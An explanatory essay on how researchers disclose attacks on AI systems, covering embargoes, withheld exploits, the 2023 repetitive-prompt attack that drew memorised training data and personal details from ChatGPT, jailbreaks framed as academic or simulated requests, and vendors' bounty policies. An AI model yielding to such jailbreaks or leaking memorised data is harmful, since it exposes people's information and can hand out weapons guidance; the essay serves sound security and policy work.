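# How researchers publish attacks on AI systems safely: private disclosure, withheld details and demonstrations on retired models

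## What attack research is and what its authors hold back

Attack research finds and reports ways to make an AI system break its rules, leak data or reveal its workings. Academics, government institutes and independent testers do it, usually on a system that another company, the vendor, makes or runs. The work belongs to a field called adversarial machine learning. AI systems learn from data by statistical methods, which opens lines of attack that ordinary software does not have, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

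The best-known attack is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, some harmful requests got through when the prompt presented them as academic work or as part of a simulation. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

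Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it learned from. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with copyrighted books on four commercial systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once jailbroken, produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without any jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. Copyright holders have the most to lose from this attack, and the result matters to lawsuits over whether models contain copies of books.

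Model stealing means copying a model's abilities or hidden parameters by questioning it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. That was commercial copying. Researchers, by contrast, study model stealing to learn how much of a hidden model an outsider can recover through ordinary access.

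### Three ways of holding back

Anyone who finds such an attack has to decide what to tell the vendor, what to print, and when.

Private disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. The time between the two, called the embargo, lets the vendor prepare a fix while few outsiders know about the flaw. Ahmed and colleagues wrote to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025 and said they would publish after 90 days. Three of the four acknowledged the message. The team went ahead with publication when the period ended on December 9, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems. A fix may have been hard, or a vendor may not have thought it urgent.

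Researchers may also describe the general kind of attack (the attack class) but leave out the working prompt, text string or program that carries it out (the exploit). This is meant to make attacks harder, because a reader learns that the attack is possible but has to redo the work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Experts can often rebuild missing code from a good paper but novices cannot, so leaving out the code hinders the least capable attackers most. It also hinders less capable defenders, and later work by other people often supplies the missing tools.

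The UK AI Security Institute told the two affected companies about the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) at least six weeks before publication, and withheld the code and attack strings. It also watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public text, and concluded that copying it would still take substantial work. Few researchers run such a test, and more often they simply judge that withholding details is enough.

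Withholding details and telling the vendor are separate choices. *PAST2HARM* (2026), on jailbreaks of AI systems that produce images, does both. Its authors notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, redacted the sensitive pictures, and reserved the full dataset for vetted researchers. *ADVERSA* also omits the exact prompts, on the ground that they could give attackers uplift, meaning a gain beyond what existing tools provide. But its author told no vendor before publication, because the literature already described the general tricks. That reasoning seems doubtful, since a vendor may know an attack class well without knowing which wordings get past its current model.

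The remaining practice is to show results only on a retired model, one that its vendor has withdrawn or replaced. Readers can see that the attack worked but have no live model to use it on. Ahmed and colleagues got some of this protection without planning it. By November 29, 2025, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series, from which they had extracted the most text, was no longer available in Claude's chat interface. However, the team had used the developer interface, which a vendor can keep open for longer. The protection also depends on the attack failing against newer models, and a successor built similarly may share the weakness.

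### How software security arrived at the embargo

The practice of warning the vendor and withholding the exploit comes from software security, but the argument behind it predates computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins in 1853 with the locksmith Alfred Hobbs, who argued that discussing weak locks openly served the public because it encouraged people to invent better ones.

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread itself from machine to machine, infected several thousand computers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was founded that year in response, according to *CERT's Current Process* in Gray Hat Hacking. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and acts as a coordinator, a third party that receives a report, passes it to all affected vendors and schedules its publication.

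Security specialists then argued for more than a decade about how widely to share details of flaws. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every detail public as early as possible, so that potential victims would know as much as attackers did. Their opponents wanted to tell only the people who could fix the flaws. On Zardoz, a closed mailing list of around 1990, cautious members only hinted at new bugs. Some readers complained that hints were useless, while others feared that full instructions would leak. Bugtraq, a public list, opened in 1993, partly out of frustration with CERT/CC. Its policy was to publish flaws whatever the vendor did.

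By 2000 the argument had narrowed to exploits. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, quoted Marcus Ranum, founder of a security company, as saying that "full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning novices who run attack programs that other people wrote. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, a security information site, replied that an exploit was often the best way to explain a problem, and that some vendors would not work on a flaw until somebody proved that an attacker could use it. Vendors also had a fair complaint, because that same week a researcher had given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before publicising a flaw in its web browser.

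That October, Hernan (2000) announced a compromise in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, but would still not publish exploit code. The deadline met the demand for openness, and withholding exploit code met part of the demand for secrecy.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline and explains why. Large organisations already find that deadline tough, so a shorter one would not realistically help. Never publishing would not work either, because people who find flaws would feel driven to publish on their own to make the vendor act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if there are signs of active attacks, or later if a flaw requires changes to a technical standard. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that attackers "don't need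 45 days", as Government Technology reported.

One episode soon supported the ban on exploit code. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated sample attack code for a flaw in database software. He later realised that the makers of the Slammer worm, which infected some 75,000 victims within minutes, may have used it as a template, and he came to doubt that publishing such code was always worth the harm. This is a single, uncertain case, but it shows how an exploit can save an attacker work even when the flaw is already public.

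People used to talk about responsible disclosure, in which the finder sets the disclosure date and the vendor has to adapt to it. They now talk about coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and vendor negotiate the date, sometimes through a coordinator. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* makes this distinction. Ahmed and colleagues followed the older pattern, because they announced their 90 days instead of negotiating them. They took it from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in anyone's software.

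The AI field has adopted these ideas but lacks most of the procedures and institutions that support them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the norms for reporting AI flaws as lagging far behind those of software security. Some vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that jailbreak bounties usually come with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the signer to reveal findings. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a set date, these agreements may never expire. Outside the bounties, researchers often cannot tell whether they have a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

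### Why publish at all

A researcher who tells only the vendor about a flaw may avoid helping attackers, but also leaves users uninformed. CERT/CC holds that people who depend on a flawed product deserve to know about the flaw and how the vendor handles it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think this applies even more strongly to machine learning. When a vendor cannot fully repair a system, its users have to decide how far to rely on it, and they need to know about the risk to decide well.

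Other vendors need the information too. If a jailbreak found on one company's model also works on a competitor's, a private report to the first company leaves the second exposed, and an NDA may stop the finder from warning the second. A vendor also has more reason to answer a report if it expects a public account in three months. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response.

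Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying these arguments to AI unchanged. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics also borrowed arguments from software security, and two master's students rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the case for openness in software depends on certain conditions. Patches are usually quick to make, they fix the flaw completely, and they spread easily. Someone else is also likely to find the same flaw independently, so secrecy gives little protection. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

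They worried most about misuse that exploits social habits, such as faking a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which no company can patch. Jailbreaks are easier to address because a vendor can change its system. How much the vendor can change depends on how AI flaws differ from software bugs.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Language models behave probabilistically, so a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A traditional bug sits in the code, and a given input will usually either trigger it every time or never. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A spam filter will miss some messages, for example, so only a reliable way to get past it counts as a discovery. A report therefore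 needs statistical evidence, such as how often an attack works and over how many attempts. In the book experiments, GPT-4.1 took about twenty times as many attempts to jailbreak as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Simply calling both models vulnerable would hide that difference. Outsiders also struggle to confirm a fix, because a vendor can change a hosted model without visibly changing its version.

**A fix may block one prompt without removing the cause.** A programmer can often correct a software bug with a small local change, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, so there is seldom one faulty line to correct. Lohn and Hoffman cite the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers against subtly altered pictures. The defence cut accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on over a billion images, yet the altered pictures still fooled the system more than half the time.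 They concluded that the security community should expect slow and partial fixes.

Researchers and vendors disagree about how far this holds for chatbots. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A short embargo can achieve a good deal if they are right, but if Google is right, it will often end before the weakness is fixed.

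In the CSET brief, Lohn and Hoffman recommended that disclosures include exploits more often, partly because attacks on machine learning were then brittle and of little practical use. That reason has weakened since chatbots came into general use. A novice can now paste in a working jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Lohn and Hoffman's other reason, that defenders need working examples to test their systems, still holds. Giving exploits only to vetted researchers is an attempt to meet that need without making the exploits available to everyone.

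**Attacks transfer between vendors.** An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works on another. A flaw that many vendors share is hard to keep secret, as the best-known software case shows. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Sixteen people met privately at Microsoft to plan a response, and vendors released their patches together on July 8, but details leaked onto a blog within two weeks. AI models can share a weakness even when the companies that make them share no code, and whoever finds it may not know which models are affected without attacking them all. CERT/CC has already dealt with jailbreaks that affected several vendors, as Cullen recorded for it in 2025.

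**Open-weight copies cannot be recalled.** When a model runs only on its vendor's servers, a repair can reach every user at once, unlike repairs to most installed software. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the vendor cannot patch those copies. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closely similar problem with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Lohn and Hoffman compare unfixable models to old versions of Windows that no longer receive updates, where the user carries the risk. An embargo on an attack against an open-weight model can give people time to add outside filters or move to another system, but there will never be a date when every copy is safe.

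### What to ask of each case

Because of these differences, the word "responsible" in a paper's ethics statement conveys very little, and the answers to four questions are more informative. Did the researchers tell one vendor, every vendor whose model the attack might affect, or a coordinator? What did they withhold, and could a moderately skilled reader reconstruct it from the paper? Did the vendor fix the flaw? Did anyone outside the company check whether the fix covered the whole class of attack or only the reported prompts?

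Whether anyone misused a published attack is the hardest question to answer, because the vendor holds the usage records and a successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet. If no misuse is known, the researchers' restraint may have worked, but it may also be that nobody wanted to use the attack or that nobody looked for misuse.

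## Ninety days' private notice: extracting ChatGPT's training data, 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output parts of its training data. They followed Project Zero's timetable, giving OpenAI 90 days' private notice before publishing the attack. The paper included the working prompt, so any protection had to come from the embargo. Ahmed and colleagues followed the same timetable two years later in their work on copyrighted books.

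### What the team recovered

Every language model the team had studied memorised some of its training data, and an earlier attack had extracted about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The standard attack extracted almost nothing from ChatGPT. The team attributed this to alignment, a later stage of training that turns a model that continues any text into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. But alignment had only hidden the memorised text, and a simple, repetitive prompt made the model stop responding as an assistant and go back to producing text in the style of the Internet.

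Most of this output was nonsense, but some of it matched existing web pages word for word. The team compared it with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched that text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in usage fees. In their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they said this came to several megabytes and estimated that a larger budget would yield about a gigabyte.

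The gigabyte figure is a rough estimate. The sample from ChatGPT was too small for the statistical method the team used on other models, so they assumed that ChatGPT would keep yielding new passages along the same curve as GPT-Neo, an open model. But their automatic matching missed many copied passages. When team members searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, whereas the nine-terabyte collection contained only 70.

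The team checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of them. They verified this information by finding it on the web, so everything they verified was already online. The attack gave no control over whose details came out, so a search engine would have been more useful to an attacker looking for a particular person. The danger is greater for a model trained on private records, and the team warned practitioners not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards".

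### From discovery to publication

Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, while working on attacks for an unrelated paper. The paper on the ChatGPT attack gives this as the date of discovery, but the blog post adds that Nasr and his colleagues did not understand what they had until July 31, when they first compared the outputs with a public dataset and found long matches. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, discussed the details with the company, and published on November 28, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models in the study, including LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon.

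The prompt was not much of a secret during those months. In early August several other people discovered it independently, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like the team in July, they did not realise that the strange text was training data. Engineers at Dropbox, the file-storage company, had found a related weakness in April 2023. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that repetitive input could make ChatGPT ignore its instructions, and that Dropbox published this finding in the summer.

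So Nasr and colleagues withheld mainly the explanation. This was probably worthwhile, since people who took the output for gibberish had little reason to collect it in bulk. But anyone who had seen the August posts could have run the same comparison at any time before November.

### What OpenAI changed

The researchers' blog post distinguishes an exploit from a vulnerability, the underlying flaw that the exploit takes advantage of. In ordinary software, for example, if a website passes visitors' input straight to its database, a firewall can drop any request containing one dangerous command, but other harmful requests will still get through until somebody rewrites the program. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was the repetitive prompt, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised a lot of its training data and could depart from its aligned behaviour. The researchers expected that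 OpenAI could easily filter out such prompts, but that the model would still contain the memorised text.

OpenAI installed a filter, but the date is uncertain. Breitenbach and Wood say in one passage that it came after the paper's release and in another that it was in place by then. The first blocked prompt they show is from January 4, 2024. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* says its reporters tried some of the published prompts and could not reproduce the result, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked. Some defence was probably running when the embargo ended. In the paper, the researchers thank OpenAI for working with them on a defence.

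In January 2024 the Dropbox engineers found that a slightly different kind of repetition passed OpenAI's filter and drew memorised text from GPT-3.5, the model in the original study. The variant also worked on GPT-4, which Nasr and colleagues had not covered. Dropbox told OpenAI on January 24, and OpenAI asked it to wait 90 days before publishing. By January 29 a broader filter was blocking the variant, and OpenAI let Dropbox publish on March 19, after 55 days.

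Judging by these dates, 90 days is poorly suited to either kind of repair. OpenAI needed at most five days to extend its filter. Removing memorised text from a model is far harder and would probably require retraining it. Even then, the usual remedy of removing duplicate passages from the training data may not help much, since Nasr and colleagues found that open models trained this way leaked only slightly less.

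Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether OpenAI had made the deeper repair. The team took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already recited, gave it the opening of each, and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them. An auditor using this test would have concluded that the model had memorised very little, so a clean result after a patch is weak evidence that the vulnerability has gone. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the group describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover training text, up from one in the 2023 paper.

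### What the embargo protected

Almost a year after publication, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 checked whether the repetition attack still worked on consumer products. For *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, its researchers tried well-known jailbreaks by hand on 17 popular chatbots and text generators, with results as of November 10, 2024. The repetition attack drew training data from only one product. Across all 17, it succeeded in 2.4% of attempts, or about ten of 425. If all ten successes came from the one vulnerable product, the attack worked there about 40% of the time.

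The evidence for that leak is weaker than in the original study because it rests on a match with a single web page. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 suggests that products built on older or private models may still be at risk. It withheld all the product names, which avoids directing attackers to the vulnerable product but also leaves that product's users unaware of the problem.

The embargo gave OpenAI time to block one prompt before thousands of people read about it, which offered some protection to anyone whose details ChatGPT had memorised. It did not remove the memorised text, and it did little for products that ran on other companies' models. Nasr and colleagues had contacted the makers of the models they studied, but a firm that had built an app on one of those models might not have heard about the attack until November 28.

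The researchers treated the ChatGPT attack as OpenAI's problem because it had failed on every other commercial model they tried. Less than four months later, Dropbox reported that repetition attacks also worked on other companies' models and on open-source ones. Dropbox still published the script it had used to find working inputs, although the new filter covered only OpenAI's models. OpenAI's customers were by then reasonably safe from the script, but companies running open-weight models had to build their own defences.

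### How evaluators write embargoes today

Some organisations that test AI systems now write their disclosure rules in advance. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, dates version 1.0 of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* August 27, 2026. The lab undertakes to tell the affected vendor about a new security vulnerability first, and generally to tell the public within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the vendor is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The limit applies to publicly available systems, so a flaw in an unreleased model has no fixed publication date. If an attack seems likely to work on other models, Transluce may also warn their developers and the platforms that host them.

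Sixty days would have been more than enough time for OpenAI's second filter, but nobody outside the company can say whether it would have been enough for the first.

Transluce's policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. An evaluator must therefore commit to a policy before it knows which company its next finding will embarrass. How much this achieves depends on the policy's terms, and Transluce wrote its own. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) mentions that Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the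 Forum.

**Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.** Most of what Transluce finds falls outside the 60-day rule, which applies to security vulnerabilities. To count as one, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully help malicious users cause concrete, near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Traditional software flaws generally qualify, as do a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks.

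Transluce classes nearly everything else as a behavioural flaw, including flattery of users, deception, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the vendor about these flaws at all, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the vendor is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This seems sensible, because a report that a chatbot flatters its users is of very little use to an attacker but can help a customer choose a different product.

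Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It is especially cautious about open-weight models, which nobody can patch. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, has a similar policy. It identifies hazardous material using outside experts and a reference set of requests that models should refuse, and it tells readers if the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers see its reports early and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results.

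To protect the integrity of its evaluations, Transluce may give the vendor representative examples and withhold other attack strings, which it can use later to check whether a fix covers the wider problem. This addresses the weakness that Dropbox exposed at OpenAI, where the first filter matched the published attack too closely. SecureBio similarly keeps some test questions private and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

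A company may get no advance notice if it lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or if it has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This exception protects testers and gives vendors a reason to behave better, but it can harm the vendor's users, who had no say and may face a published attack before any fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that several large companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, so the exception could apply quite often.

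Transluce sometimes signs an NDA to get privileged access to a system, and that contract can override everything else in the policy. Transluce then promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the contract allows. This may turn out to be the largest exception, since the evaluators who see the most of a system are also the most likely to have signed such a contract. The September 2026 open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to let the evaluators they host keep full editorial control and be open about their findings and terms of access.

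Companies can influence evaluators without a contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access to do so. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators who hope to be invited back will write favourable reports. The same hope could also persuade them to accept a longer embargo.

### Does an embargo need a feasible fix?

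Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible. A good argument for this requirement is that when no repair is possible, delaying disclosure harms users without benefiting them.

The ChatGPT case complicates this argument because the flaw could mean either the prompt or the memorisation behind it. OpenAI could block the prompt within days but could not have removed the memorised text within any ordinary embargo, so an evaluator applying Transluce's definition could put the discovery in either category. When researchers plan to print an exploit, a patch for it should probably count as a fix, even if the vulnerability remains, because it stops readers from using what was printed. If Nasr and colleagues had planned to announce only that ChatGPT leaked training data, the case for waiting would have been weaker. It would still have had some force, since the prompt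 was already circulating and readers could have connected it to the leak.

Researchers also have trouble judging from outside whether a fix is feasible. Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about whether vendors can fix jailbreaks quickly, and a researcher who knows nothing of a vendor's defences is less able to judge than either. Often the only way to find out is to tell the vendor, so doubts about a fix are a better reason for a short embargo than for giving no notice. If the vendor replies within two weeks that it can do nothing, the researcher has grounds to publish early.

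If a flaw is both dangerous and unfixable, researchers can announce that it exists and leave out the method instead of publishing everything at once, which is roughly what Transluce's exception for hazardous information allows. People other than the vendor can then protect themselves. The warning about privacy-sensitive uses, for instance, didn't depend on publishing a prompt or having a patch. Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, built a detector for repetitive input and planned to release it to others. Customers like Dropbox could have used advance notice too, but only the companies that made the models got the 90 days.

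## What AI companies accept: a study of 264 disclosure policies

Private disclosure needs a vendor that accepts reports and has somebody to read them. OpenAI had both in 2023, when Nasr and colleagues sent it their draft, and rules like Transluce's 60-day limit are written for vendors that have both. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. It found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report one, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

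### How the team chose vendors and read their policies

The team took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to choose suppliers, and merged duplicates to reach 264 companies. They did not rely on marketing because many companies call a product AI when it contains very little. The 264 include makers of large models and firms that sell code assistants, chatbots and data-analysis platforms. The team left out consultancies and companies that had only put a chatbot on their website.

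They looked for each company's policy on bug bounty platforms, through web searches, and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found 168 documents. The other 96 companies either had no policy or had one the team couldn't find after repeated checks, and a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have had the same trouble.

Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as a type of attack the vendor refuses or a reason for refusing it. Two members independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team also used archived web pages to date 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and August 2025.

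About 40% of the 264 vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% invited reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Most of the vendors with no reporting channel were companies that few people would try to jailbreak. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors.

### Which attacks are in scope

A vendor may welcome security reports but refuse reports about jailbreaks. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them (27%). Vendors more often accepted reports about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection put it in scope (71%), as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, also called model stealing (90%).

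These percentages leave out every vendor that never mentioned the attack. Of all 264 vendors, three (about 1%) said in a public policy that they wanted reports of jailbreaks. That figure probably understates what vendors accept in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own programs, although its policy does not mention AI. Vendors also often handle jailbreaks in private programmes, and ten ran private bounties whose terms the team could not see.

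Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that would harm the vendors themselves or their customers. When a policy described AI flaws by their result, such as access to another customer's data, the vendor accepted them in 91% of cases. Google said it accepted reports of model extraction because models contain sensitive intellectual property. The victim of a jailbreak is often someone with no dealings with the vendor, such as a person the jailbreaker goes on to attack.

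### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 (17%) proactive because these vendors told researchers what to do with at least some AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports and often supplied testing guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, paid nothing for AI reports but gave researchers another place to send them.

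The 115 silent vendors (44%) accepted security reports but did not mention AI in their policies. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne hosted the policies of 49 of these vendors and let researchers label a report as an AI flaw, but researchers could not tell in advance whether the vendor would consider it.

Of the 103 restrictive vendors (39%), 96 had no reporting channel and seven explicitly refused AI reports. Piao and colleagues suggest that many of those without a channel may be young firms that lack formal security processes. One of the seven that refused, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

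The profiles don't reliably show whether a company accepts jailbreak reports. The study classes Google as an active supporter, but Google rejects them. OpenAI's profile has also changed since then, because it opened a public bounty for AI safety problems in March 2026. The bounty covers prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI instead invites researchers to apply to occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026).

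### Comparison with incidents and research

The team also compared the policies with publicly reported AI failures and academic research. For the failures, they used 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated up to December 2024, that involved vendors in their sample. For the research, they used papers from four large security conferences between 2020 and 2024. The paper reports 260 of these in its abstract but 359 in its description of the method, so its percentages for research are best read as approximate.

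Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The conference papers, like the policies, dealt mostly with technical attacks. Part of the mismatch arises because security conferences favour technical work, while the database depends heavily on the press, which is more likely to notice a chatbot's false statement than a quiet theft of model parameters. The mismatch is less worrying for private disclosure, because a false statement is usually public by the time it reaches the database, too late for an embargo to help.

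Vendors were slow to respond to some research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules. The first policy to mention AI, Tripadvisor's in December 2018, excluded AI products.

Vendors seem to have reacted faster to attacks on chatbots, but the evidence is weak. Piao and colleagues write that Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020, giving the month as March in one passage and June in another. Both dates look too early, because by the researchers' own account people began discussing the attack widely only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

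### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Vendors gave several reasons for refusing reports of jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five objected that researchers could not reproduce the flaw consistently. Four accepted the risk because they considered it low, and two, including OpenAI, said they had no direct way to fix the flaw.

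The objection about reproducibility is the easiest of these to answer. OpenAI's 2026 bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, and a vendor could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks.

Google gave a reason specific to jailbreaks, which is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This makes sense in ordinary security, where a flaw matters when it lets one person reach another person's data or machine. It also makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it fails when the output is instructions for a weapon, because the people in danger are outside the session.

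Google also argued that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes nearly the same thing about any AI model, yet Anthropic pays for jailbreaks because it expects people to keep finding them and wants to hear about the serious ones before criminals use them. The two companies disagree mainly about whether an incomplete fix is worth paying for.

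Another of Google's reasons for refusing jailbreak reports is that fixes take long-term work, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Even if Google is right, slow fixes seem a better argument for a long embargo than for refusing the report, because a vendor that knows about a jailbreak can at least watch for people using it.

Google prefers users to report problems inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google did not promise to act on reports sent through either. These tools may be adequate for reporting a single bad answer, but someone reporting a universal jailbreak needs to describe the method that produces many of them.

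Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some vendors may also fear lawsuits, though their policies do not say so, because a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who gave this warning in 2024, but have no direct evidence that this fear explains why any particular company ignored a report.

### Bounty terms for biology and for cyberattacks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives its terms as of March. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its bounty would become an ongoing private programme. Anthropic launched a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026, after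 the US government intervened over the model's safeguards. The cyber programme's terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes, even for jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed | No |
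| Publication | Under the NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other vendors | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Who grades the finding | OpenAI | Anthropic, by an internal rubric | Anthropic, with a draft scale it has published |

OpenAI asks applicants to its programme for their name, affiliation and experience. Some selection is reasonable, since participants receive dangerous questions to test the model with. Participants in Anthropic's programme also get free access to a version of the model for testing.

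Both programmes now concentrate on biology. In 2025 OpenAI set entrants ten questions on biology and chemistry, but its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April 2026, set five, all on biological safety. Anthropic's test questions are also about biology. A jailbreak that worked only for chemical weapons would therefore not qualify for the main reward at either company, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

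The rewards have grown quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and later raised this to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. The companies evidently value these reports, but higher rewards may also tempt researchers to accept terms they dislike.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, the test questions, the safeguards, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may publish what they submit.

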